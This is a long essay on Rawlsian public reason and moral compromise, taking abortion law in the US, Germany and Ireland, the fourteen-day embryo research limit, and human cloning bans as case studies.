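He also rejects the rest of Rawls's advice to the losers. He argues that a majority vote does not bind people to accept gross injustice, and he doubts that Rawls would have accepted such a vote if the injustice had engaged Rawls's own sympathies. He thinks a law that protects newborns imposes a contested doctrine just as much as one that protects fetuses. The only plausible reason he finds against rescuing fetuses by force is that it would start a civil war the rescuers could not win. Rawls's term for peace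 kept for that reason alone is a modus vivendi.

### Accommodation in place of a majority

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont shares Rawls's view of what a public reason is but not his belief that such reasons are complete. In *Religious Pluralism in a Deliberative Democracy* (2014), she lets citizens argue from any conviction they sincerely hold, provided they can show, against objections, that the policy they favor treats everyone as free and equal. She thinks both sides of the abortion debate have met their obligations, since one side objects that a ban violates women's fundamental rights and the other objects that a permissive law violates those of fetuses. In her view, they still disagree about personhood, and public reasons cannot resolve that disagreement.

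In such a case Lafont recommends a compromise that both sides can live with, at least for as long as they disagree, rather than simply enacting what the majority wants. Each side believes that fundamental rights are at stake, so each can understand why the other will not let the majority decide the matter as it would an ordinary policy.

Moreso (2023), in *Cristina Lafont sobre la completitud de la razón pública*, asks how anyone could reach such an accommodation. He lists questions that divide his own country, Spain, including euthanasia, surrogacy, prostitution, legal gender and a law permitting abortion in the first fourteen weeks, which had been before the Constitutional Court for more than ten years (the court upheld it in 2023). If public reason cannot answer any of these questions, he argues, it is a severely limited doctrine, and citizens get a mere modus vivendi instead of the overlapping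 consensus that Rawls promised. He hopes that people can reason from principles of intermediate generality and from analogies such as Thomson's violinist, but he admits that he has no conclusive argument that public reason is complete.

Moreso is too quick to treat compromise as a modus vivendi, since people may also keep a compromise because they think a bare majority should not decide who has a right to life. Whether they do is partly a matter of fact, which we can test by seeing whether one side still keeps the compromise when it becomes strong enough to get more.

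Another critic doubts that they should compromise at all. May (2005), who defends abortion rights, considers a suggestion by the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson that the state fund abortions only from the taxes of people who support abortion rights. Objectors, who are already free not to have an abortion, would then also be free not to pay for other people's. May rejects this suggestion, along with four general arguments for a principled compromise on abortion, and concludes that there is no obvious reason to seek one. He agrees that people who learn from their opponents that they were mistaken should change their position, but he counts this as correcting a view rather than compromising.

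### The United States since Roe

In 1973 the US Supreme Court held in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protects a woman's right to end a pregnancy until the fetus is viable. The ruling overrode the laws of almost every state. Rawls's account of legitimate law is hard to apply to the ruling because so few people voted on it. By Finnis's count, about fifteen justices decided the main abortion cases up to 1992, and he knows of no evidence that those who upheld the right were following public reason in Rawls's sense. He recalls a radio program on which a man the BBC identified as Justice Lewis Powell said he had voted in *Roe* for what he would want for his daughter if she were pregnant. That reason was humane, but it did not rest on an ordering of political values, as Rawls's public reason requires.

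Compromise seemed possible for a time after the Court gave states more room to regulate abortion in 1989, and many prominent commentators called for moderate laws. A writer in The American Prospect (1990) called their view "profoundly mistaken", and noted that more than half a million Americans had rallied in the capital within a year to defend or restrict abortion rights. The Court reaffirmed the right to abortion in 1992. Opponents of the right worked to change the Court's membership, and in 2022 a new majority overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and returned the question to the states.

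Rawls had looked favorably on leaving a different issue to the states. In 1997 he and five other philosophers asked the Court to recognize a right to assisted suicide. The Court refused. In an interview the following year, which Moreso quotes, Rawls offered a good political argument for the refusal, that states could debate the question and adopt different views. He knew some people made the same argument about *Roe*, and said he had no opinion on whether the country would have done better without it.

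Since 2022, voters in more than ten states have approved measures protecting abortion rights, and four more states voted in November 2026. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026), Virginia added a right to reproductive freedom to its constitution, and Nevada approved an amendment protecting abortion until viability for the required second time. Idaho voted against lifting a ban on nearly all abortions, after the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints had given $1 million to the campaign to keep the ban.

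Missouri's abortion ban took effect on the day of *Dobbs*. Voters replaced it in 2024 with a right to abortion until viability. Legislators responded by proposing to restore a ban with some exceptions, but voters rejected the proposal in 2026. It would also have barred gender-transition treatment for minors, so KFF's *Abortion on the Ballot in 2026* (2026) examined the two subjects together when analyzing the state's voters. A citizen who wanted only one half of the proposal could not vote for her own ordering of political values on abortion.

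The losing campaigners did not treat these results as final. The leader of Students for Life, an anti-abortion group, blamed weak Republican leadership and wrote that "we lose elections and babies die," according to the Salt Lake Tribune. But the public may be tiring of the subject. In a Pew poll from October 2026, 46% of voters called abortion very important to their vote, down from 56% before the 2022 midterms.

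Letting states set their own abortion laws has not separated the two sides either. The national number of abortions has risen slightly since 2022, largely because abortion pills, which cross state lines, have become easier to get. In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted a New York doctor for prescribing the pills to a Louisiana resident, and New York's governor refused to extradite the doctor. Neither state can have the law it wants while the other keeps its own. A Louisiana prosecutor sees New York as protecting a person who kills Louisiana's unborn children, while New York's officials see Louisiana as trying to punish a doctor for practicing lawful medicine.

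### Unlawful but unpunished in Germany

West Germany's parliament voted in 1974 to stop punishing abortion in the first twelve weeks, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in February 1975. Two years earlier, in *Roe*, the US Supreme Court had said that it need not decide when life begins. The German court held that the constitution's right to life covers the unborn and obliges the state to protect them, even against the mother. Finnis praises the German judges for facing the question, though he complains that they have not followed through consistently. After the ruling, parliament allowed abortion only for particular reasons, such as danger to the woman's health, rape or serious hardship.

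East Germany had permitted abortion on request in the first twelve weeks since 1972, so unification in 1990 left Germany with two incompatible abortion laws. In 1992 parliament adopted a single rule, under which an early abortion after counselling was "not unlawful." The constitutional court struck down those words in 1993. It required the law to keep treating such abortions as unlawful, but allowed parliament to protect the fetus by counselling the woman instead of threatening her with prison.

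The 1995 law follows this distinction. Neither the woman nor the doctor commits a punishable offense if the doctor performs the abortion within twelve weeks of conception and the woman has attended counselling at least three days earlier. The abortion is still unlawful unless there is a medical reason or the pregnancy resulted from rape. The counsellor must encourage the woman to continue the pregnancy but leave the decision to her. Public health insurance does not normally pay for the procedure itself, although the state covers women with low incomes. Nearly all recorded abortions in Germany take place under this counselling rule.

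Many people on both sides find it hypocritical, but it gives both something they care about. Opponents of abortion get legal recognition of the right to life of the unborn, and supporters get a procedure in which the woman makes the final choice. The drawback is that about a hundred thousand women a year have abortions that the law classes as unlawful.

The rule has also lasted through changes of government. The Social Democrats and Greens did not liberalize it when they governed from 1998 to 2005, and the Christian Democrats did not tighten it while they led the government for the next sixteen years. The left's restraint proves little, because the court would probably have struck down a more liberal law. The right had more freedom to change the rule, since the court had accepted stricter laws before, so its restraint is some evidence for Lafont and against Moreso's assumption that an accommodation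 is only a truce.

Recent events are less reassuring. In April 2024 a government-appointed expert commission recommended making early abortion lawful. Later that year members of parliament introduced a bill to do so, but it did not reach a final vote before the election of February 2025. That summer the Social Democrats nominated Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor who had served on the commission, to the Constitutional Court. Many Christian Democrats refused to support her, largely because of her views on abortion, and she withdrew. Such fights over judges had been rare in Germany. The 1995 rule survived both episodes, but opponents of a more liberal law had noticed that the rule depended on who sat on the court.

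### Ireland's two large majorities

Ireland's 1983 constitutional amendment on the equal right to life of mother and unborn passed by 67% to 33%, but this large majority did not settle the matter. In 1992 the attorney general obtained a court order to stop a suicidal fourteen-year-old, pregnant after rape, from travelling to England for an abortion. The Supreme Court lifted the order and ruled that the constitution allowed abortion when the mother's life was at risk, including from suicide. In 1992 and again in 2002, voters rejected government proposals to remove the risk of suicide as a ground for abortion. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis in a Galway hospital after staff refused her request to end a pregnancy she was already losing.

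The government turned to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members of the public, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. The members spent five weekends hearing doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners from both sides. In April 2017, 64% of those voting favored allowing abortion without requiring a reason, though they differed over how late in pregnancy it should be allowed. A parliamentary committee narrowed this to twelve weeks, and the government published an outline of the law it would introduce, so that voters knew what repeal would lead to.

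On May 25, 2018, Ireland voted for repeal by 66.4% to 33.6%, nearly the reverse of the 1983 result and within a few points of the Citizens' Assembly's vote. The Assembly's hundred members, who had studied the question for months, reached much the same conclusion as more than two million voters, most of whom had not. The Assembly may therefore have changed fewer minds than its admirers suppose. Its larger effect was probably to show politicians that they could safely propose the change.

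This is the closest of the three cases to what Rawls described. Citizens voted directly on a fundamental question after a debate largely in terms of women's health, compassion and the protection of life, and most of the losers accepted the result as law but still thought it wrong. Doctors may decline to perform abortions but must refer the patient to someone else. An official review in 2023 recommended making the law's three-day waiting period optional, and most of the argument since has been over such details.

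### Stalemates and settlements

A stalemate here means a conflict in which each side still believes it can win outright and acts on that belief. In a settlement without agreement, people still disagree about what is right, but the main parties stop trying to overturn the law. By these definitions, the United States as a whole is in a stalemate, though a state such as Nevada may have settled the question for itself. Germany has had a settlement for thirty years, with some recent strain, and Ireland appears to have one too.

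The American conflict over abortion is better explained by what the Supreme Court's rulings gave the losing side than by the Court's intervention itself. *Roe* gave opponents of abortion very little before viability, and *Dobbs* gives a woman in Idaho no federal right to abortion. The German court's rulings gave each side part of what it wanted. Some legal scholars blame the American conflict on the Supreme Court for taking abortion away from the legislatures before they could work out a compromise. Germany makes this hard to believe, because its court struck down two laws and went further than the American one in dictating what a new law had to say. The American conflict has also continued since the Court withdrew in 2022.

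Party politics probably matters more. From about 1980 Republicans and Democrats took opposite sides on abortion, so every election for president or Senate became partly a vote on the next Supreme Court justice. A party with members on both sides has little to gain from reopening the question. German party leaders let their members vote by conscience in 1992, and some Christian Democrats supported the more liberal bill. Fianna Fáil, then Ireland's main opposition party, did the same in 2018, when its leader favored repeal and many of its members of parliament opposed it.

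What the losing side must do to change the law also matters. Rawls told the losers to keep arguing, but under *Roe*, Americans who persuaded most of their state still could not change its law on abortion before viability. They needed five Supreme Court justices to overturn *Roe*, which took 49 years. Irish opponents of abortion need only persuade a majority of voters. The 1983 amendment had fixed the answer in the constitution, where nobody could adjust it for a suicidal fourteen-year-old. The 2018 amendment made the law easier to change by authorizing parliament to legislate on abortion without specifying when it is permissible, so changing the twelve-week limit does not even require a referendum.

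Eight years is not long, however. The 1983 amendment was nearly nine years old when her case reached the Supreme Court.

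## Embryo research: compromise on a fixed limit

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors join egg and sperm in a laboratory dish, usually produces more embryos than a couple can use. Scientists have wanted to study the spare ones since before the first IVF baby was born, in England in 1978, but studying them normally means destroying them. People who think an embryo has the same right to life as a child regard this as killing. Others see the embryo as a cluster of cells and find little to object to. The British Parliament responded in 1990 with a fourteen-day limit on how long scientists may keep a human embryo growing in the laboratory, and more than a dozen countries now have the same limit in law.

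### A rule that neither side would have written

The fourteen-day limit is a moral compromise rather than an overlapping consensus, because each side settled for less than it thought right. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what law each side would write alone. A Catholic and a Protestant who both believe in religious freedom would each write a law protecting it. In 1984 the strongest opponents of embryo research would have banned it, and its strongest supporters would have allowed it for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive.

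A moral compromise is also harder to justify than an ordinary bargain. Two people who haggle over a car give up only money when they compromise, but someone who believes that embryo research kills human beings seems to consent to killing if she accepts a law that permits some of it. She needs a reason to accept the law that does not depend on thinking it correct. One such reason is that her fellow citizens disagree with her in good faith and have as much claim as she does to a law they can live with. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, defends the limit on similar grounds, arguing that it is valuable because it is a compromise.

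### One number, two reasons

A US ethics board first proposed the fourteen-day limit. The federal health department could not pay for IVF research until the board had reviewed it, so thirteen board members, among them the philosopher Sissela Bok and the Catholic theologian Richard McCormick, held eleven public hearings and read more than two thousand letters and submissions. In the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), they agreed that an embryo deserves "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person. They also noted that many embryos die naturally, citing one study's estimate that only 37% of fertilized eggs survive to birth. They found the research ethically acceptable on several conditions, including that nobody keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than fourteen days, by which time an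 embryo in the womb has normally finished implanting.

In 1982 the British government appointed its own committee of sixteen, under the philosopher Mary Warnock. According to Cavaliere, the members considered setting the limit at day five, when implantation begins, or at day eleven, when they thought it ended. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, suggested the primitive streak instead, a line of cells that appears at about day fourteen, when the embryo starts to form the layers from which its organs will grow. The streak is visible under a microscope and marks the last point at which one embryo can split into twins. McLaren said that if she had to name the stage at which she began being herself, she would choose this one.

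She thought an embryo that may still become two people is hard to describe as one particular person. Some opponents of research reply that a flatworm can be cut into two living flatworms, yet it was still one flatworm before the cut. The streak therefore proved nothing about the embryo's moral status, but it gave the committee a reason for the limit that most people could understand. The Americans had reached the same limit through implantation, which suggests that people could agree on when to stop for different reasons.

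### Why the committee could agree on a number

*Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (Warnock, 1985) describes how the committee reached its position. Many witnesses, and some members, began by asking when life begins. Warnock thought the answer would settle nothing, because eggs and sperm are also alive and human. Others asked whether an embryo has rights. It had none in existing law, so they were asking what moral rights it ought to have. A third question, whether an embryo is a person, seemed more factual. Warnock followed John Locke in treating "person" as a status that law and morality confer, rather than something an observer could discover. She concluded that all three questions were disguised ways of asking how people ought to treat an embryo, and that the committee should ask this directly.

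The majority permitted research for utilitarian reasons. It had already helped infertile couples and promised further benefits, and an embryo cannot feel pain. But if pain were all that mattered, a scientist could keep embryos growing for weeks under anaesthetic, and Warnock thought nobody would tolerate that. The majority therefore limited the research, based on a judgment that she called intuitive "and, perhaps, sentimental."

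Critics on both sides complained that the committee had dodged the question of moral status. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), partly defends the committee, explaining that it never claimed that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day fourteen. Warnock wrote more bluntly that up to that day the embryo "did not count," although anyone who used one still had to show that the research was essential. It is hard to see how the majority could have allowed scientists to destroy embryos without deciding at least that an embryo is not owed a child's protection. But the members did not have to agree on why. They could support the limit whether they believed that moral status begins with individuality, begins with a nervous system, or grows by degrees.

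The fourteen-day limit was also easy to enforce. "Everyone can count up to 14," Warnock said later, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, and everyone can keep and examine records. An inspector can check a laboratory's log without deciding whether embryos have souls. A limit on AI capabilities would need a quantity that inspectors could check as easily. A number is also easier to compromise on than personhood, because it can be adjusted by small amounts, while a being usually either is a person or is not. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed seventeen days and the British Medical Association fourteen, a difference small enough to negotiate.

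The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibits keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of fourteen days, not counting any time the embryo spent frozen. A scientist who breaks this rule can face up to ten years in prison.

### What each side gave up

Three of the committee's sixteen members rejected all embryo research. They argued that an embryo is potentially a person and that the law must protect it as it protects actual persons. Warnock was not persuaded, since an egg is also a potential person if certain conditions are met. Four more members would have allowed research on spare embryos but not the creation of embryos for research. Warnock admitted that the committee could find no halfway position on the basic issue, because it had to recommend either limited research or none.

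The 14-day limit gave the three strictest dissenters almost nothing. It restricts how long scientists can keep an embryo alive in the laboratory, not how many embryos they destroy, so it does little for someone who thinks every embryo has a right to life. The rest of the law offered the dissenters more. Scientists need a licence for each project and must show that they cannot do the work without human embryos. An inspectorate checks on them, and people from outside science and medicine help decide who gets a licence. Opponents also got a principle they could appeal to later. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* points out that respect for the embryo's "special status" is still the stated basis of British law.

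Supporters of research gave up the freedom to choose their own projects and accepted a ban on all research after day fourteen. The terms were lopsided in their favour, because the ban stopped no work that was possible at the time. Nobody could yet keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. The fourteen-day limit was mainly a compromise between people who wanted research and people who thought an embryo matters more as it grows. Parliament outvoted many of those who believed that embryos have full rights from conception.

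In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban research on IVF embryos. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) takes the vote as a sign that much of society found the committee's proposals abhorrent. The bill failed only because its opponents used up its parliamentary time. Scientists then campaigned for five years. They set up a voluntary licensing body and began to call the embryo before day fourteen a "pre-embryo," which made the committee's value judgment sound like a biological distinction. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease. Members of Parliament, voting by conscience, then voted 364 to 193 to allow research. Hammond-Browning attributes the reversal to the scientists' united front and to growing divisions among religious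 groups.

By 1990, supporters of research had a large majority but still kept the limit. This is some evidence that the limit was more than a truce, although it was easy for them to keep because they gave up nothing by doing so.

Embryo research was also easier to settle than abortion because no woman was pregnant with the embryos. Banning the research would not have forced anyone to carry a pregnancy, though it might have delayed medical knowledge by a few years. The government had helped by instructing Warnock's committee not to consider abortion.

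### Withholding the money in the United States

American politicians never managed to separate embryo research from abortion. The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey urged the Ethics Advisory Board to reject IVF partly to spare a nation already divided over abortion further trauma, according to Americans United for Life's *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021). The government had made no new grants for IVF research since August 1975, and Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that experiments had virtually ceased as a result. The board's 1979 report could have ended the freeze. The members found federal funding ethically acceptable, though they declined to advise how much, if anything, the government should spend. But the board lost its funding in 1980, and no administration appointed another. Since the rules still required a board's approval, researchers could not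 get federal money.

Congress later created its own bioethics board. Hostetler's *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel* reported that disagreements over abortion among the board's twelve members of Congress were delaying its first study. Meanwhile, IVF clinics kept treating patients. The National Academies began a study of the field because they were concerned that, without federally funded research, IVF practice was pushing the limits of the science behind it.

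Congress removed the requirement for a board in 1993, but in 1996 it passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which it has renewed ever since. The amendment forbids the health department to spend money on creating human embryos for research, or on research that destroys them or knowingly exposes them to more than a small risk. It does not restrict research funded from other sources. In 1998 privately funded scientists at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Government lawyers concluded that the amendment barred federal money for destroying the embryo but not for later work on the cells.

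In August 2001, President George W. Bush narrowed federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to lines that already existed on the day of his announcement, so that the funding would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos. The administration had counted more than sixty such lines, but only about twenty proved usable. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and President Obama removed the cut-off date in 2009.

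American policy thus resembles Gutmann and Thompson's proposal for abortion. It keeps opponents' taxes from funding the destruction of embryos and leaves supporters free to continue with private money. As a compromise it has lasted thirty years, almost as long as the British one. But it does little for people who object on the embryo's behalf. The United States has no national licensing system for privately funded embryo research and no federal law that sets a time limit. According to *Federal ethics council releases report on ART*, the President's Council on Bioethics, whose members disagreed deeply about embryos, recommended a legal limit of between ten and fourteen days in 2004. Congress did not enact one, and American scientists kept to fourteen days because of their professional guidelines.

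### The limit begins to cost something

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept human embryos alive for twelve to thirteen days, roughly twice as long as anyone had reliably managed before. Both teams stopped before the 14-day limit, although no federal law required the American team to. Within months, scientists and ethicists called for a longer limit.

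Calls to extend the fourteen-day limit had little success at first. A 2017 workshop held by the Nuffield Council, an independent British ethics body, found no strong grounds for expecting longer embryo culture to bring rapid progress. In 2021, however, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed culture beyond fourteen days from its list of forbidden research. It called for public discussion and said specialist committees could consider individual projects where the public supported such work and local law allowed it. The change mattered most in countries like the United States, where professional rules had been the only national restraint.

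Most official proposals since then have recommended 28 days. The Dutch Health Council did so in October 2023, as BioNews reported. The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, proposed the same limit in 2024, with scientists applying case by case to go beyond fourteen days. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, Parliament would have to change the Act's wording on the primitive streak as well as the number of days.

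On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published the largest review of the rule since 1990 and recommended a maximum of 30 days. Scientists would have to justify a time limit for each project going beyond 14 days, and the regulator would make that limit a condition of the licence. The government has not yet changed the law. Right To Life UK, an anti-abortion group, called the proposal "macabre and deeply inhumane," according to pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026).

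The Council had also commissioned a public dialogue with more than 200 people. About a hundred of them, broadly reflecting the British population, met six times in February and March 2026 and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law and faith. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* reports that most wanted the law to keep a fixed limit but disagreed about where to set it. They thought research must not continue past the point where an embryo becomes sentient or able to feel pain. The organizers did not ask participants to vote on the options, which Right To Life UK considers a serious flaw. A vote would have made it easier to judge the Council's claim that its safeguards reflect what participants cared about, though it would not have settled the matter. Participants asked for a clear legal limit and strong oversight, but nothing in the reported findings suggests that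 they asked for 30 days.

### Whether to move the line

The medical case for extending the limit is that scientists could study the two weeks in which tissues and organs begin to form. They can now study embryos in the laboratory only up to day 14, and tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or an abortion only from about day 28. Research on the period between might explain some miscarriages, make IVF more successful, and help doctors prevent heart defects or spina bifida, in which the tube that becomes the spinal cord fails to close. The Council chose 30 days partly to give scientists more scope to study how that tube closes.

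Skeptics think the case is premature. Work on days seven to fourteen has been possible only since 2016, and an embryo in a dish may not develop after implantation as it would in a womb. Scientists can also build models of embryos from stem cells, although the Council doubts that these will ever replace real embryos, which researchers need to check the models against. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, points out that the public hears about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most from a longer limit, and that earlier promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist who welcomes the proposal, replies in effect that much about this period is not yet understood. Both can be right, since research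 may be needed even when its benefits are uncertain.

People who want to move the line also call it arbitrary, since no great moral difference separates an embryo on day thirteen from one on day fifteen. Warnock conceded that the committee could have picked another number, but said it had not drawn fourteen "out of a hat." Calling the line arbitrary doesn't show which way it should move. Cavaliere recalls that both sides made this complaint in the 1980s, supporters of research to argue for no limit and opponents to argue for no research. The same complaint applies to a thirty-day limit. Participants in the dialogue cared most about the ability to feel pain, but that develops many weeks later, so it cannot explain why research should stop at day thirty.

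The new numbers rest on a different kind of reason. McLaren chose the primitive streak because of what it might mean for the embryo. Advocates of 28 days chose that limit because scientists can get other tissue from then on, and the Council chose 30 because of what scientists want to observe. Someone who accepted fourteen days because she thought an individual begins at the primitive streak has no similar reason to accept 28 days or 30, by which time the embryo's heart has been beating for about a week.

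The case for keeping the limit depends more on public trust than on embryology. Cavaliere argues that governments set up bodies like Warnock's committee to assure the public that someone outside science was watching, and that changing the limit only because research has become useful and feasible would neglect the people whose views the compromise was meant to respect. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, likewise attributes the rule's success to its clarity and stability and urges care in changing it. Smajdor suggests, more cynically, that a limit on something nobody could do was perhaps never a moral constraint, only a signal of what the public would accept.

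Her suspicion fits the timing, since calls for change came almost as soon as the limit began to restrict research. It fits less well with what the leading laboratories have done since. They have had ten years to ignore the rule in countries where it is not law, and have instead asked governments and professional bodies to change it, as people do when they feel bound by a compromise they no longer like. But if the limit's authority came from agreement, new medical benefits only justify seeking a new one. The Council has yet to show that people who accepted fourteen days with reservations would accept thirty.

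### How far public reason narrows the dispute

In *Public Reason, Bioethics, and Public Policy*, Fleck (2024) argues that Rawls's idea of public reason can narrow a dispute in bioethics without resolving it. Citizens first discard proposals that rest on a comprehensive doctrine, misstate the science or sacrifice all other values to one. Several reasonable policies usually remain, and citizens choose among them through ordinary democratic debate.

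Fleck argues that citizens can decide about embryos without a complete theory of personhood, by looking at how people already treat them. If a laboratory caught fire and a researcher could save either her five-year-old daughter or a tank of a thousand frozen embryos, even firm opponents of abortion would tell her to save the girl. About 40% to 60% of conceptions fail naturally, yet nobody treats this as a public health disaster that kills millions of people a year. Fleck infers that hardly anyone really regards an embryo as the equal of a child, and that a ban on IVF or on all embryo research would be illiberal. But he also holds that anyone who alters an embryo meant to become a child must be nearly certain of not harming that child.

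These examples are good evidence about people's intuitions, but they do not prove as much as Fleck wants. The researcher may save her daughter because she loves her, or because the girl would suffer, and most people would save their own child before a thousand strangers without thinking that strangers lack a right to life. Fleck also presents a philosophical claim as science. He tells his students that he was never an embryo, because he came into existence gradually, through consciousness, language and relationships, and he calls this a scientific fact. George and Wolfe start from the same biology and conclude that every adult was once an embryo, so the disagreement is about what a person is, which embryology cannot settle.

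He is more convincing about the choices left after the first step. Citizens who reject both a total ban and treating embryos as mere laboratory supplies can still choose a limit of 14, 28 or 30 days, or a separate limit for each project. His account gives no reason to prefer one of these over another. Participants in the British dialogue ended in much the same position, since they broadly supported a fixed limit but did not agree on the number.

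Fleck's method would also have changed what happened in 1984. He would presumably have told the three dissenters on Warnock's committee that their view of the embryo could guide their own lives but not the law. The other members would then have had less reason to make concessions to people who shared that view. Scientists would still have needed some supervision, but requiring them to show that their research could not be done any other way makes most sense as a concession to people who think every embryo destroyed is a loss.

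## Human cloning: a ban supported for different reasons

Few people defended cloning a child when it first looked possible, in 1997, and few do now. Catholics, secular liberals and most biologists all opposed it within weeks, whereas embryo research had taken years of bargaining over how many days an embryo could be grown in the laboratory. Yet the US Congress never passed a law against cloning children, and the United Nations never adopted a treaty. Both deadlocked because the same technique can also produce embryos for research, and people were as divided over that as they had been in the earlier embryo debate.

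In somatic cell nuclear transfer, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of an ordinary body cell and prompts the egg to divide as if it had been fertilized. The resulting embryo is almost genetically identical to the person who supplied the body cell. In reproductive cloning, a doctor transfers the embryo to a womb, and if it survives, the child will be that person's much younger twin. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists destroy the embryo after about five days to extract its stem cells, hoping to grow tissue that a patient's immune system will not reject.

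### The case against cloned children

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's udder cell. They started with 277 eggs, obtained 29 embryos fit to transfer, and got one lamb. Attempting this in humans with a similar success rate would clearly have put women and babies at risk.

Danger to the child is the clearest public reason against reproductive cloning, because people can accept it whatever they believe about God or embryos. A legislature can stop doctors from trying a procedure that usually ends in death or injury without first settling a puzzle raised by some philosophers, which is how a cloned child could be worse off when the child would not otherwise have existed. But the safety argument no longer applies once the procedure becomes safe. President Clinton's bioethics commission relied mainly on safety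 in its 1997 report, so it proposed a moratorium that would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

Opponents who wanted a permanent ban needed other reasons. Many argued that reproductive cloning was contrary to human dignity, as UNESCO declared in November 1997. Catholics could endorse the word because they believe human beings are made in God's image, and Kantians because they believe nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Others took dignity to mean having a unique genome, which can't be right, since identical twins have no less dignity than anyone else. If dignity means equal standing as a citizen, it is a political value, but a state could protect it without a ban by giving cloned people the same rights as everyone else.

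Others worried about the family. A woman who gave birth to her own clone would be raising her twin, and her parents would also be the child's genetic parents. Rawls counted the family among society's political concerns, so citizens may raise this worry in public reason. But adoption and sperm donation already separate genetic parents from the people who bring up a child, and those families mostly manage. A more serious worry is that the child would grow up beside someone who had already lived with her genes, and would be under pressure to repeat or improve on that person's life. Liberals of all kinds care about a child's freedom to form her own plans. How much cloning would threaten that freedom depends on the parents, and many parents also burden children who aren't clones with expectations.

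The most carefully defended objection is that cloning turns children into manufactured goods. Finnis takes this objection from the Catholic theologian Germain Grisez and defends it in the same 1998 lecture that contains his criticism of Rawls on abortion. He argues that a product gets its meaning and value from the people who make and use it, so it has a lower status than a person. People who produce a baby by a technical procedure therefore choose to have it begin life with that lower status, even if they intend to love it as an equal afterwards. Finnis concludes that every child has a right not to come into being as a product, and that cloning violates the principle of reciprocity. He thinks the issue is fundamentally the same as in the most benevolent forms of slavery.

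None of these steps mentions God, and Finnis regards the argument as a public reason. But his test for a public reason is whether its evidence and criteria are available to everyone. Rawls's test is whether other reasonable citizens could be expected to accept the conclusion, which is harder to pass here because, as Finnis himself says, the argument also implies that ordinary IVF is wrong. By 1997 IVF had produced hundreds of thousands of children. Their parents can accept that nobody should treat a child as a product and still deny that a technical procedure makes her one, without rejecting anyone's equality.

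Gilbert Meilaender, a Lutheran theologian who testified to Clinton's commission, had also objected to reproductive technology long before cloning. But part of his testimony, which Finnis quotes, could appeal to people who accept IVF. He called cloning "far less a surrender to the mystery of the genetic lottery" than earlier techniques. Parents who use IVF still leave their child's combination of genes largely to chance, whereas a person who clones chooses all of it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas later made a similar argument about genetic design, that people cannot relate as equals if one has designed the other. This is probably the best candidate for a lasting public reason against cloning, though it rests on a contested view of how much genes matter to who a person is.

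Utilitarian bioethicists mostly had no objection to cloning in principle and opposed it only while it was dangerous. Safety was therefore the only reason for a ban that everyone shared, and it would no longer apply if cloning became safe.

### Why Congress could not ban what nearly everyone opposed

Members of Congress began introducing bills within days of the news about Dolly. The bills soon split into two groups, as The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* recounts. Those supported mainly by Republicans would have banned creating any cloned embryo, while those supported mainly by Democrats would have banned only transferring one to a womb, so scientists could still use cloned embryos in research. Senator Dianne Feinstein's 1998 bill, an early example of the second kind, carried a fine of $1 million and would have expired after ten years.

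The House of Representatives passed a ban on all cloning in July 2001 by 265 votes to 162, and passed it again in 2003. The Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204.

People who opposed creating cloned children voted against a ban limited to that practice. They objected that such a law would allow people to create a cloned embryo but forbid them to let it develop into a child. Critics called this "clone-and-kill," and Meilaender said it would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law." Opponents also doubted that the police could enforce the ban, because once laboratories held stocks of cloned embryos, a doctor could secretly transfer one to a woman, and no court would then order her to have an abortion.

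Firm opponents of embryo research wanted to ban all cloning, while firm supporters wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. Both groups wanted to outlaw creating cloned children, but each preferred no law to the other's ban. Some members of Congress, including some of the 63 Democrats who voted for the House bill in 2001, preferred either ban to no law, but there were never enough of them in both chambers at once to pass one. It also mattered that going without a law would do little harm, because no competent scientist was about to clone a child.

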